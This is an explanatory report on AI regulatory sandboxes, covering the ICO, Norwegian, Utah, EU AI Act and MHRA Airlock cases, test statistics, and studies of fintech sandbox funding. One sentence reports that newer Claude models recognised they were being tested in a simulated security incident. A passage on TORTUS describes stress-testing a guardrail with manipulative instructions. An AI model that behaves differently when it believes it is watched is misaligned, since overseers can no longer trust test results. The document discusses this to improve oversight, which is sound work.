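Onfido, a British company, checks people's identities online for banks and other clients. A new bank customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and Onfido's software estimates whether the faces match. The company thought its software probably worked less well for some ethnic groups, and a customer the software fails to match may not get an account. In July 2019 Onfido joined the sandbox run by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

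Onfido could measure error rates without a regulator, but it needed to know whether the law allowed it to. To compare groups, it had to label faces by likely origin, and the law gives extra protection to data that reveals ethnicity. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), the labels counted as protected data, but Onfido could probably use them under a provision for monitoring equal treatment. The provision doesn't cover decisions about particular individuals, uses likely to cause substantial distress, or data about anyone who has objected. Onfido's lawyers might have reached the same view on their own, but they couldn't have known that the regulator agreed.

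Onfido's labels were crude because they were based on the country that issued the document, so anyone with a French passport was labelled European. If the software works badly for Black faces, this method counts its errors on Black French citizens as errors on Europeans, and the gap between groups looks smaller than it is. Onfido planned to use finer categories later. The ICO wrote that Onfido had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly, but it gave no error rates and referred readers to the company's own research paper.

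In one Norwegian project, the country's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud joined the Data Protection Authority in working with Akershus University Hospital, which was developing a tool to predict heart failure. They considered whether the tool could discriminate, and whether it is unjust for a tool to diagnose some patients better than others. Engineers can measure that difference, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it is acceptable. The project was also short of data. According to Ranjbar et al. in *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, information on protected characteristics such as ethnicity is generally unavailable, and using it may conflict with other rules.

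### Privacy and explanation

The software company Simplifai built a machine-learning product that records and archives e-mails for public bodies. The product met a need, because Norway's public administration reportedly loses more than a quarter of its important information through poor archiving. But people write to public bodies about their illnesses and debts, and they don't choose the software that processes their messages. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Simplifai and NVE* describes how the authority and the company examined whether privacy law allowed public bodies to use the product. NVE, the Norwegian water and energy directorate, joined them to work out how a public buyer can make an informed choice.

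Simplifai could have secured the e-mails on its own, but it needed help to tell its customers what the authority would accept. This mattered because a public body is unlikely to buy a product that may turn out to be unlawful.

In a sandbox, an authority can insist that the people who use a model's output understand it well enough to disagree with it, even though the sandbox can't make an opaque model transparent. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority stressed the need for this understanding with a model that predicts sickness absence, because advisers at NAV, the welfare administration, have to judge each prediction independently.

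The ICO considered a similar problem at Onfido, which sends its clients a detailed report and a recommendation rather than a yes or no. The ICO still expected banks to give a failed check a lot of weight, and wrote that they should not refuse a customer without taking another step, such as asking for more information. A customer might never learn why the software failed to match her face, but she could at least prove her identity another way.

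### Responsibility

Data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. Companies that buy AI services usually assume that the supplier is only a processor. Onfido's sandbox plan did not mention which role Onfido had, but the question came up during the project, and the ICO concluded that it probably had both. Onfido is a processor when it checks a customer for a bank, but it is a controller, with a controller's duties to that customer, when it uses her photographs to train its software.

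A supplier and its clients would have trouble agreeing on who holds the duties, because each has a reason to leave them to the other. A regulator doesn't have that incentive, and its answer also applies to other AI suppliers that train on their clients' data.

A customer may still struggle to reach the responsible company. Many banks put their own branding on Onfido's software, so she may not know that Onfido exists. If she asks Onfido to delete her photograph, Onfido works out which client sent it and puts her in touch with them. The ICO thought this procedure was probably lawful.

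### Reusing personal data under Article 59

Fairness and privacy can conflict, because a developer may need more personal data to find out whether a system discriminates. Article 59 of the AI Act, the exception that lets sandbox participants reuse existing personal data for certain public interests, eases this conflict. The European Commission's *Article 59*, an online copy of the amended text, lists the conditions, which include these:

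- The firm needs the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough.
- The firm keeps the data in an isolated environment that only authorised people can enter.
- Nobody shares personal data created in the sandbox outside it.
- The firm watches for high risks to people's rights and can stop using the data.
- The firm deletes the data when it leaves the sandbox or when the retention period ends.

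Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a heart-failure model misses more cases in a small ethnic minority. It has records from the ordinary treatment of 20,000 patients. The minority makes up 2% of them, or 400 patients, of whom 40 developed heart failure. The model misses 20% of cases among other patients but 35% in the minority, or 14 of the 40. If the model were equally good for both groups, it would miss 14 or more of the 40 by chance only about 2% of the time.

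With only 4,000 records, the hospital would have eight minority cases, and the model might miss three of them. A model that worked equally well for all groups would still miss three or more of eight about 20% of the time, so the hospital couldn't tell bias from chance. The larger sample gives a much clearer answer, but it puts five times as many patients at risk from a leak, and they gave their data for treatment rather than testing.

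Isolation and deletion reduce that risk but don't remove it, because the firm keeps the trained model, which can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. Deletion also makes the bias test harder to check. The firm has to keep the test results in its technical documentation, but after it leaves the sandbox, nobody can repeat the test on its copy of the records.

Patients may not learn from the sandbox itself that their data is being reused, because the authority only has to publish a short summary of the project's objectives and expected results on its website. But the European Commission's *Recital 140* states that all other rights under data protection law continue to apply.

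Firms outside the areas listed in Article 59 could easily misread it as a general permission to use personal data. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, asked the Commission to state in a recital that every sandbox project still needs a valid legal basis for using such data. The Commission adopted the final sandbox rules on 10 November 2026. Their recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), provide for the involvement of data protection authorities whenever a project uses personal data, but omit the statement the EDPS requested.

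The CV firm can't use Article 59, but it can use sensitive data to check its tool for bias under the separate permission described earlier. That permission applies only where other data would not work, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*.

### The duties of medical research

Doctors who test a drug on patients owe them duties that the profession wrote down after serious abuses. The main ones are in the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and has revised several times. The AI Act applies some of them to real-world tests outside a sandbox, in rules reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 60* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*. For Doctronic's prescription renewals, the duties come from its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

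| Duty | Medical research | EU test outside a sandbox | Doctronic pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed consent | Yes, after an explanation of the risks | Yes, in writing, with an exception for police | Patients acknowledge a set of disclosures and agree to take part |
| Independent ethics review | A committee must approve the study | Only if another law requires it | Not required |
| Fair choice of subjects | Researchers must justify involving vulnerable groups | People who are vulnerable through age or disability need suitable protection | Open to Utah residents with an eligible prescription |
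| Right to withdraw | At any time | At any time, with deletion of personal data | Patients can ask for a human doctor at any time |
| Compensation for harm | Researchers must ensure it | Ordinary liability law | Ordinary liability law |

The EU's consent requirement is weaker than it looks. A firm must explain the test's purpose, its length, the right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Drug researchers must explain the risks, but Article 61 mentions only the "possible inconvenience" of taking part. A firm could tell applicants that its form takes ten minutes longer without telling them that the tool may wrongly reject them.

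Approval also differs from an ethics review, where a committee that missed its deadline would delay the study. A public authority must approve the plan, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the firm may go ahead unless national law forbids tacit approval.

The Act also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's output. Article 60a, which the EU added in 2026 for products such as cars, keeps consent and the right to withdraw but drops this condition. If a car brakes too late, nobody can reverse the effects. The consent requirement doesn't protect pedestrians either, because the Act defines subjects as only the people who participate in the test.

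These rules do not automatically apply inside a sandbox. The European Commission's *Recital 141* presents consent as a guarantee for people affected by tests that firms run outside one. Inside a sandbox, Article 58 of the Act leaves the authority and the firm to agree on safeguards. The recitals of the November rules mention neither test subjects' consent nor ethics review. Supervision may protect a job applicant from harm, but it doesn't let her choose whether to take part. An authority can still require both consent and ethics review, and it should do so for any test that affects decisions about people.

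The supervising authority is also less independent than an ethics committee. Under the November rules, sandboxes are meant to promote competitiveness and speed up market access, and authorities may consider a project's contribution to competitiveness when choosing participants. A data protection authority has neither goal, so it is a better check on the plan.

In Utah, Doctronic must give patients its name and contact details, and the information about AI, data use and complaints described earlier. Patients must acknowledge all of this before the system handles their request. The agreement's list of disclosures does not include the risk of a wrong renewal or the state's commitment not to enforce a licensing rule. Doctronic's application adds that patients will receive notice of the programme and will consent to take part, but it does not specify what the notice will contain.

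Companies can reasonably object to taking on every duty that medical researchers have. They change their products constantly and usually learn from their customers' reactions without asking an ethics committee. If live tests needed a committee's approval but releases did not, some firms would skip the test. A firm's duties should therefore depend on how the test affects people. A firm that runs the CV tool on stored applications needs to keep the data secure and have a legal basis for using it. If someone could lose an interview because of the tool, the case for consent and outside review is much stronger.

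### An applicant who cannot refuse

Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job with one of the two employers testing the CV tool, and the application form asks whether she agrees to take part. She has the right to refuse without any disadvantage, but she has been out of work for months and suspects that the employer will drop anyone who seems difficult. Her consent would hardly be free, even though it would be informed.

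An employer testing a CV-ranking tool could make it safer for applicants to refuse to take part by having a recruiter rank their CVs instead, and by not telling whoever makes the final choice which applicants the tool ranked. This protects applicants who refuse but distorts the test, because those who expect the tool to treat them badly are the most likely to refuse.

Suppose half of the older applicants have a gap in their careers. The tool rejects all of them, 84% of the other older applicants, and 80% of younger ones. The true difference in rejection rates between older and younger applicants is 12 percentage points, enough to trigger the plan's hard stop at ten. If two-thirds of the older applicants with career gaps refuse and everyone else agrees, the measured difference falls to eight points and the test continues.

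The Act's exception for police suggests another approach. If asking for consent would make a police test impossible, the police may test without it, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. A test of a hiring tool can't easily meet that condition. Even if a recruiter reads every CV the tool rejects, so that its rejections harm no one, moving one person onto a shortlist of five pushes somebody else off.

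Before the tool affects anyone's chances, the firm could run it with the rankings hidden from recruiters to see whether it rejects older people more often. The live test could then involve fewer people.

After the release, applicants would still have no easy way to refuse the tool, and the consent rules for testing would no longer apply. Anyone who thinks it wrong to expose applicants to the tool without their free consent therefore has an even stronger reason to object to the release, unless the test has shown that the tool is fair.

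### A patient with few alternatives

A woman in rural Utah takes pills for high blood pressure. Her doctor has retired, the nearest practice can't see her for six weeks, and her pills run out on Friday. Doctronic offers to renew her prescription for $4, the price reported in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. She reads the disclosures and agrees.

Having poor alternatives doesn't by itself make her consent invalid, and the offer gives her an option she didn't have before. But the company could still exploit her by using her situation to impose terms she would otherwise reject, such as the $200 limit on claims that the state's AI office found in Doctronic's terms of service.

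She also has other options. A pharmacist could give her an emergency refill for 30 days or for the quantity last supplied, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic itself sells a video visit with a doctor for $39. The state should compare the pilot with these options, as well as with going without pills, to judge whether it helps her.

Because she has no regular doctor, she needs the renewal more than a patient who has one, but no doctor who knows her will notice if her kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription. The free remote appointment that the office wanted Doctronic to recommend would give her a real alternative, and a clinician might notice what the system missed.

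Some patients with even less access can't take part at all. Drug Topics (2026) notes that the process requires an internet connection and a photograph of an old label, which may exclude people less comfortable with technology. The office admits it doesn't know how patients who choose the service differ from others. Good results among people who manage the process easily would therefore be weak evidence about the people the pilot is most meant to help.

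### Public risk and private gain

The Utah Medical Licensing Board complained that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the state has no interest in any company's financial results. That answers the accusation about the state's motives, but a critic could still argue that the duty to protect patients was overridden, whatever those motives were.

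Patients bear the risk of a wrong renewal, while Doctronic gains customers, learns where its system fails, and gets results it can show to other states. Patients also pay to take part, which would be unusual in a drug trial. If people take a risk that benefits a company, they should know about it beforehand and be assured of compensation if they are harmed.

The agreement limits what Doctronic can gain. The company may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymised form, and it needs the office's approval to mention the agreement in promotional material.

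Defenders of the pilot reply that patients are also harmed without it. The office cites an estimate linking about 125,000 U.S. deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. It adds that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. For psychiatric renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce points to areas with too few mental health providers.

The estimate of deaths shows that the problem is serious, but not how much of it faster renewals would solve. Some people stop taking their pills because of the price or side effects, and others forget. The pilot had also produced no robust evidence of benefits in its early months.

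An invented example shows why it matters who takes part. Suppose 10,000 patients use the system, and 1,000 of them would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Without it, 2% of those 1,000 would have been admitted to hospital, so the system prevents 20 admissions. It also makes mistakes that a doctor would have caught, and these put 0.1% of all users, or ten people, in hospital. The system prevents more admissions than it causes, but nine of the ten people it harms could have got their medicine elsewhere.

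If the pilot admitted only the 1,000 patients with no alternative, it would still prevent 20 admissions and cause only one. Even if mistakes were three times as common among patients without a regular doctor, it would cause three. The company would earn less and learn more slowly, and the results would apply to fewer kinds of patient. But everyone who took the risk would have a strong reason to want the service.

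The reply is weaker for the CV tool. Human recruiters discriminate too, but few applicants go without a recruiter the way some patients go without a doctor. The exception is when an employer gets so many applications that nobody reads them all.

Where patients are at real risk of going without medication, that risk supports running a test but doesn't justify every condition attached to it. For example, Doctronic's terms limit what a patient can claim, and that limit doesn't help her even if she can't get her pills anywhere else.

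### Redress for test subjects

Someone harmed in a test needs to know that there was a test, who ran it, and what the system did. Article 61 helps with the first two by requiring that each subject receive a dated copy of the consent form, which includes the firm's contact details and the test's registration number.

She can also ask for the system's decision to be reversed, but this works only while the job is open. After that she would have to claim compensation, and she would probably struggle to prove that she would have been hired.

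The Utah agreement preserves patients' legal remedies against Doctronic, but it makes one of them harder to use. It exempts the AI system from telehealth providers' normal duty to create medical records and make them available to patients. In its application, the company promises to log every decision for review but doesn't state who may see the log. A patient who believes the system ignored her answer about a side effect might need that log to prove it.

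Doctronic also denied in its terms of service that its services create a doctor–patient relationship, which malpractice claims usually require. The state's AI office proposed deleting this wording for renewals.

The office could also have required compensation directly. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the state's AI law lists restitution to users among the terms an agreement can set. Doctronic's agreement has no such term. A fixed payment for each confirmed mistake would help patients whose injuries are too minor to justify a lawsuit. It would also help in the CV test, where a rejected applicant may be able to show that the tool misread her CV but not that she was rejected because of the mistake.

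## How well a sandbox test predicts what happens after release

A sandbox result can justify a release only if the system later behaves much as it did in the test. A test with too few cases can miss a rare fault. Even a large test can mislead if the users, the software or the people checking the system change afterwards.

### How many cases a test needs

If a firm tests a system on 250 people and nothing serious goes wrong, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of serious events is below 1.2%. This assumes that each case has the same probability p of a serious event, so the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1.2%, that chance is 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is even lower.

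If a test runs n cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, a firm needs about 30,000 cases without a failure.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But if the system then handles a million cases, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 serious events. Participants made a similar point at a workshop held by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator that runs the AI Airlock sandbox. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their observation that a low error rate before release can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used.

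Small tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that affects one case in 100 has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 250 cases. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is 22%, and for one in 10,000 it is about 2%.

### Legion Health's thresholds

Legion Health is a virtual psychiatric clinic whose AI system will renew prescriptions for common depression and anxiety medicines under an agreement with Utah. The company planned to start by the end of the year, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026).

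Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets a minimum rate at which doctors must agree with the system's decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a doctor to review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must be above 98%. For the next 1,000 requests, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and the rate must be above 99%. After that, doctors check a random sample each month.

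Agreement on "more than 98%" of 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, because five would make exactly 98%. If doctors would disagree with the system on a share q of all such requests, the chance of exactly k disagreements in the first 250 is C(250, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of 250. If the system's true agreement rate is 97%, q is 0.03, and the chances of zero, one, two, three and four disagreements are 0.05%, 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.8% and 7.2%, which add up to about 13%.

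The same method works for the next 1,000 requests, where the system can have at most nine disagreements.

| True agreement | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 13% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The review of 250 requests separates good systems from mediocre ones rather poorly. The review of 1,000 separates them much better, but by then patients may get their medicine before a doctor has looked at the request. A system with 97% agreement that passed the first review by luck would handle about 330 more requests, on average, before failing on its tenth disagreement.

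Passing doesn't prove that true agreement is above the threshold either. At 95% confidence, four disagreements in 250 are consistent with true agreement as low as 96.4%, and nine in 1,000 with true agreement as low as 98.4%. If a firm could restart the count in the first review after each failure without improving its system, a system with 97% agreement would have an even chance of passing within five attempts.

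The chance of passing also depends heavily on whether a second doctor can overrule the first. A system would have a 13% chance of passing Legion's first review using Doctronic's 97% figure, which allowed overruling, but almost no chance using the first doctors' figure of 91%.

### What agreement with doctors doesn't measure

Every disagreement counts equally toward an agreement rate, whether the system requested an unnecessary appointment or missed a patient in danger. Suppose doctors would approve every request except the 1% that come from patients with a warning sign, such as early mania. A system that approved everything would agree with doctors 99% of the time. It would have an 89% chance of passing the first review, even though it couldn't detect anyone at risk.

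In Legion's system, suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy trigger an immediate review by a clinician, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. But an overall agreement rate would barely show whether these checks work.

To learn how often the system misses patients with warning signs, the state would have to look only at those patients. If they make up 1% of requests, the first 250 requests would include two or three. A system that caught all three could still be missing up to 63% of such patients, because even a system that bad would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. The state would need about 60 of these patients, and so about 6,000 requests, to show that the system misses fewer than 5%. Legion could instead test the system on invented patients, which is cheap and puts nobody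 at risk, but a scripted patient may describe symptoms more clearly than a real one.

Agreement also doesn't show whether patients do well. Legion must send the office monthly reports of complaints and harm to patients' health, but without a comparison group, the state won't know how many of those patients would have had the same problems after an ordinary renewal.

### Simulated and live consultations

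A clinic can't learn how a system behaves in ordinary use from the number of cases alone. The MHRA studied this problem with seven AI medical products in 2025 and 2026. According to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), controlled tests don't reproduce real-world performance well enough to be relied on alone.

The best evidence on how well sandbox tests predict later performance comes from TORTUS, a British product that listens to medical consultations and writes the clinical notes. Its maker, TORTUS AI, describes the tests in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company wanted to know how often the notes went beyond the product's intended purpose of documentation by including statements that nobody had made in the consultation and that could affect a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. It called this drift. For instance,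 one note recorded that a patient had never worked with asbestos, though nobody had said so, which could make a doctor less likely to consider a lung disease.

The company tested two safeguards. The Shell compares each statement in the note with the transcript and removes or corrects anything unsupported. The Context Guardrail screens what clinicians type into a free-text box and blocks instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis.

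In the simulated test, the company used scripted consultations and typed a problematic instruction into the box for each one. In the live test, it ran copies of real consultations through different versions of the system in the background. Clinicians saw only the normal product, and the company kept no patient data. This table shows the share of notes with drift.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Live consultations |
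| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The simulation overestimated drift in the product without safeguards and underestimated it in the product with them. Together, the safeguards cut drift by 82% in simulated consultations but by only 49% in live ones. A regulator who saw only the simulated results would have expected the product with safeguards to produce half as many faulty notes as the live test found.

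The Shell worked in both the simulation and live use. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulation, but the company found no statistically significant effect on the share of live text that drifted. The company says this is because real clinicians rarely try to manipulate the system. A test full of manipulation exaggerates how much a safeguard against it helps in ordinary use, though the safeguard may still be worth having.

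These figures are limited because the company tested its own product and used a language model, not a doctor, to judge which statements could affect a decision. A note with drift may not have harmed anyone, because clinicians must check notes before saving them. But the company judged the simulated and live notes by the same method, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence than either figure alone.

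Some AI models also recognise when someone is testing them, as newer Claude models did in Anthropic's 2026 simulation of one of its security incidents. A test may therefore not show what these models would do if they believed their actions were real.

### Different users

People who volunteer for a test often differ from those who use the product later. Legion's patients have to opt in, be stable on their current medicine and want the same dose. Good results with them would be weak evidence of good results with patients whose condition is changing, if Utah later let those patients take part.

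The mix of users matters even if the system never changes. DeepX Health makes a tool that helps pharmacies decide which patients with suspicious skin lesions need to see a specialist. Participants at another Airlock workshop worried that British datasets contain too few images of darker skin, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*.

Suppose an AI tool for detecting skin cancer misses 10% of cancers on light skin and 30% on dark skin. If 5% of the cancers in the test are on dark skin, the tool misses 11% overall, close to its rate on light skin. In a city where 25% of the cancers are on dark skin, it would miss 15%. A larger test with the same mix of patients would only make the 11% estimate more precise.

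Performance can also vary over time. The makers of Octopath, which counts dividing cells in images of tumours, gave workshop participants a scenario in which a model detected about 91% of what it should on average, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed. Such a model can meet a fixed target on average and still do badly in some weeks. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because it assumes the risk is the same in every case.

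### Reviewers who relax

The MHRA warns against treating human review as a fixed safeguard, because reviewers may relax as they come to trust a system.

Suppose the CV-ranking tool makes a serious mistake about one applicant in 100 (the numbers here are invented). During the test, recruiters know that the authority is watching and catch 90% of the mistakes, so the remaining mistakes harm one applicant in 1,000. A year after release, the software hasn't changed, but recruiters catch only half of the mistakes, and the rest harm one applicant in 200, five times as many as during the test.

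In live consultations with both safeguards on, the transcript or the clinician's own input supported 98.9% of the statements in TORTUS notes. Workshop participants expected clinicians to become less careful with such reliable output, but the Airlock didn't measure how quickly this happens. Their expectation is an expert judgment, and the 2018 crash in Tempe is stronger evidence that people stop paying attention.

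NHS England, which oversees England's health service, wanted to test for this with Safe Summarisation, its tool for summarising a patient's hospital notes, but it ran short of time and had no established users. A related project instead tracked how much clinicians edited each summary before accepting it. The project showed that this measure can reveal when the underlying model gets worse, but a drop in editing could mean either that clinicians had grown careless or that they were satisfied with better summaries.

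A firm could separate the two by occasionally planting a mistake and recording whether the reviewer catches it. The firm would have to correct any planted mistake the reviewer missed before it could affect anyone, and reviewers would have to accept being tested.

### Software that changes

A sandbox test covers one version of a product. Many AI products depend on a model from another company. That company may update or withdraw the model, so a firm may be unable to keep its product unchanged even if it wants to.

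According to the MHRA case studies, NHS England replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Safe Summarisation and compared the two models on the same invented hospital notes. The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise but harder to read, apparently because it put more information into each one. A more capable model can therefore make a product worse in some respects.

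Small changes to the prompt can also have measurable effects. When NHS England added a few lines telling the model to write as a senior consultant, the summaries became more complete. Telling it to write as an administrative assistant without medical training made them easier to read.

NHS England also tested whether its monitoring would detect a change in the patients. It added an invented disease to the notes halfway through a four-week period, and none of its measures changed. Completeness scores fell only after it removed the symptoms and other details from the notes, leaving just the name of the disease.

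The experiment couldn't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have had enough information from the symptoms to summarise the notes properly, leaving no fault to detect. Or it may have made mistakes that the monitoring missed, because the model that scored the summaries also lacked information about the disease. NHS England had not yet calibrated the scoring model against clinicians' judgments, and the completeness scores varied widely even across 500 runs on the same notes.

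All of this took place in a simulated hospital with synthetic notes. NHS England called its plan for managing updates plausible but not proven in live conditions.

### Wider uses

After release, firms add features and find new customers, and users try things the firms never intended. Each change may look harmless, but together they can make the product very different from the one tested in the sandbox.

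The company Numan took this question to the Airlock. Its chatbot Nu coaches people in a weight-loss programme on diet, exercise and habits, and Numan doesn't regard it as a medical device. Numan was considering features that would let Nu explain blood test results and remember a user's history. Workshop participants were comfortable with general advice about food and exercise, but much less comfortable with the chatbot interpreting one person's blood results. Numan could have added memory, blood results and personal advice one at a time without any of them seeming to change the product's purpose.

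A firm can also change the risk without changing the software. DeepX asked whether it could gradually have clinicians confirm its tool's output in fewer cases. If it did, accuracy figures from a test in which clinicians confirmed every case would still apply to the tool, but not to the service patients receive.

Participants recommended technical limits to keep products within their purpose, because disclaimers don't stop anyone from using a product for something else. They also warned that people who find a regulated product too restrictive may turn to a general chatbot without those limits.

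### Staged release

A firm can release a system gradually and check the results before each expansion. The CV tool's fault reveals a medical history once in every 20,000 applications, so the firm needs about 60,000 applications for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That would take more than four and a half years with the original two employers, but 24 weeks with 20 employers of the same size. Over those 60,000 applications, the fault would reveal three people's medical histories on average.

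A firm should be allowed to expand after a set number of cases rather than a set time, because six months may cover 500 cases or 50,000. Each stage also delays the benefits for everyone still waiting, and somebody has to check the results. If a doctor needed three minutes to review each prescription renewal, the 30,000 reviews needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 1,500 hours. That much review may be worthwhile for blood thinners but probably not for vitamin E.

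### Monitoring planned before release

Staged release works only if someone would notice a fault. Participants in the MHRA workshop on monitoring agreed that firms should design their monitoring before release, including which signals to watch. A firm that waits until something goes wrong may have no earlier figures for comparison and will be tempted to choose a threshold that its product meets.

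The threshold for acting on a change in a system's performance should reflect how much harm the change would do. Across a million cases, a rise in trivial errors from 1% to 1.1% is statistically significant but may not matter. A clinic that sees only ten patients a year could miss even a dangerous decline. Eye2Gene, a tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases, has this problem because each clinic has few suitable patients, and the genetic tests that could confirm its predictions are slow and often inconclusive.

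TORTUS AI's background runs show how a firm can monitor live use without affecting patients. But monitoring usually requires someone to look at sensitive data. NHS England found that records of clinicians' edits and comments could identify the clinicians. The MHRA report also recommends that the agency have enough staff to handle any additional monitoring reports.

### Retesting after changes

A firm can agree with a regulator beforehand on which changes it may make, which tests the new version must pass and when it must go back to the old one. NHS England's plan included replacing the underlying model. Participants in the workshop on monitoring were more cautious and thought a different version of the model would usually need a fresh assessment. They also wanted firms to track small changes, because minor updates can add up to a different product.

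Frequent retesting takes a lot of work, and small retests often miss declines in performance. If Legion updated its system every month and repeated the review of 250 requests each time, doctors would have to check 3,000 requests a year. An update that lowered true agreement from 99% to 98% would still pass 44% of the time.

A cheaper method is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and have doctors review only those where the answers differ. If the answers differed in 2% of 5,000 cases, doctors would review 100. This quickly shows whether an update made things worse, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the firm still needs to check a random sample of the cases where the answers match.

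A firm that relies on retesting also assumes that it can return to an earlier version if the new one fails. That may be simple, but workshop participants doubted that a health service could easily return to working without AI once its staffing and routines had changed. A hospital that wants to keep that option has to pay for both ways of working, at least until it trusts the AI.

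## Whether sandboxes speed up development, and for whom

Staged releases and retesting slow a product down, but supporters of sandboxes expect participants to reach the market sooner because the authority clears up legal questions that might otherwise delay them for months. The best studies cover financial firms in Britain and measure whether investors gave participants more money, not how long they took to reach the market.

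### Investment in UK sandbox firms

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the FCA's sandbox in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023). Between November 2016 and April 2019, the FCA accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied, in five groups. The economists had usable investment records for 56 of the accepted firms, after excluding those that belonged to large or listed companies such as Lloyds and HSBC.

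They compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that joined later. The FCA eventually accepted all of these firms, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between firms it wanted and firms it didn't. They also compared 54 participants with 158 outside firms matched on age, industry, location, stage of business and the sex of the chief executive. Both comparisons gave similar results for investment.

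| Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Capital raised in the two years after entry | Up 15%, or about $700,000 |
| Chance of raising any capital in a given quarter | Up 3 percentage points, against an average of 6% |
| Still operating in early 2022 | 75% of participants, 60% of matched firms |
| Chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter | 0.8% before entry, 1.6% after |

The second result is larger than it looks. If a firm's chance of raising money were the same every quarter, its chance of doing so at least once in two years would rise from about 40% to 54%.

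The 15% figure is less reliable. Participants raised nothing in 94% of the quarters studied, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logs. A percentage calculated this way would change if they counted in dollars instead of millions of dollars.

The survival result is uncertain too. After adjusting for differences between the firms, the economists estimated that participants were 14 percentage points less likely to fail, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 28 points.

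Cornelli and colleagues warn that firms did not enter the sandbox at random and that it was too early to measure any benefit to consumers. The FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected firms, so some of them may be in the comparison group.

### Admission as a stamp of approval

Investors may have taken admission to the sandbox as a sign that the regulator liked the firm. In that case, a participant would raise more money even if it learned nothing from the test. Cornelli and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, but they think the FCA's supervision and advice also made investors less uncertain and reduced firms' legal costs.

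Their evidence is that participants gained more from foreign investors and from investors new to the firm, who usually know least about it. The gain was also about half as large when the chief executive had a background in law and so presumably needed less advice.

The finding about investors fits either explanation, because a stamp of approval also matters most to people who know little about a firm. The finding about chief executives is better evidence that advice helped, though 56 firms is a small sample to split into groups. But investment rose in the first quarter after entry, and the tests lasted six months, so the earliest investors can't have been responding to completed tests.

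Comparing early with late entrants accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as a more talented founder, but not fully for timing. A firm may apply to the sandbox just as its product becomes ready, when it would have looked for investors anyway. The economists found no sign that participants had begun raising more money before they entered. They also compared different investors in the same firm in the same quarter, which controls for any general improvement in the firm. That comparison shows that entry mattered more to unfamiliar investors, but it can't measure the overall effect.

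If investors mainly wanted the stamp of approval, the results provide little evidence about development speed. The stamp also becomes less valuable as more firms get one, so each participant might gain less from a much larger sandbox.

### A second study of the same sandbox

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favourable conclusion about participants. They matched each young participant with a high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year, and had investment data for 38 pairs.

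Participants had more employees than the matched firms and were more likely to raise money. But they did not raise money more often after entering the sandbox. They did so in about 20% of quarters before entry and 16% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox mostly selected stronger companies and did little to speed up their growth.

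The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the second study, the 95% confidence interval for the change after entry runs from about −8 to +6 percentage points. That range includes the first study's 3-point rise but not a rise by half, which would be nearly 8 points in the second study because its firms raised money more often.

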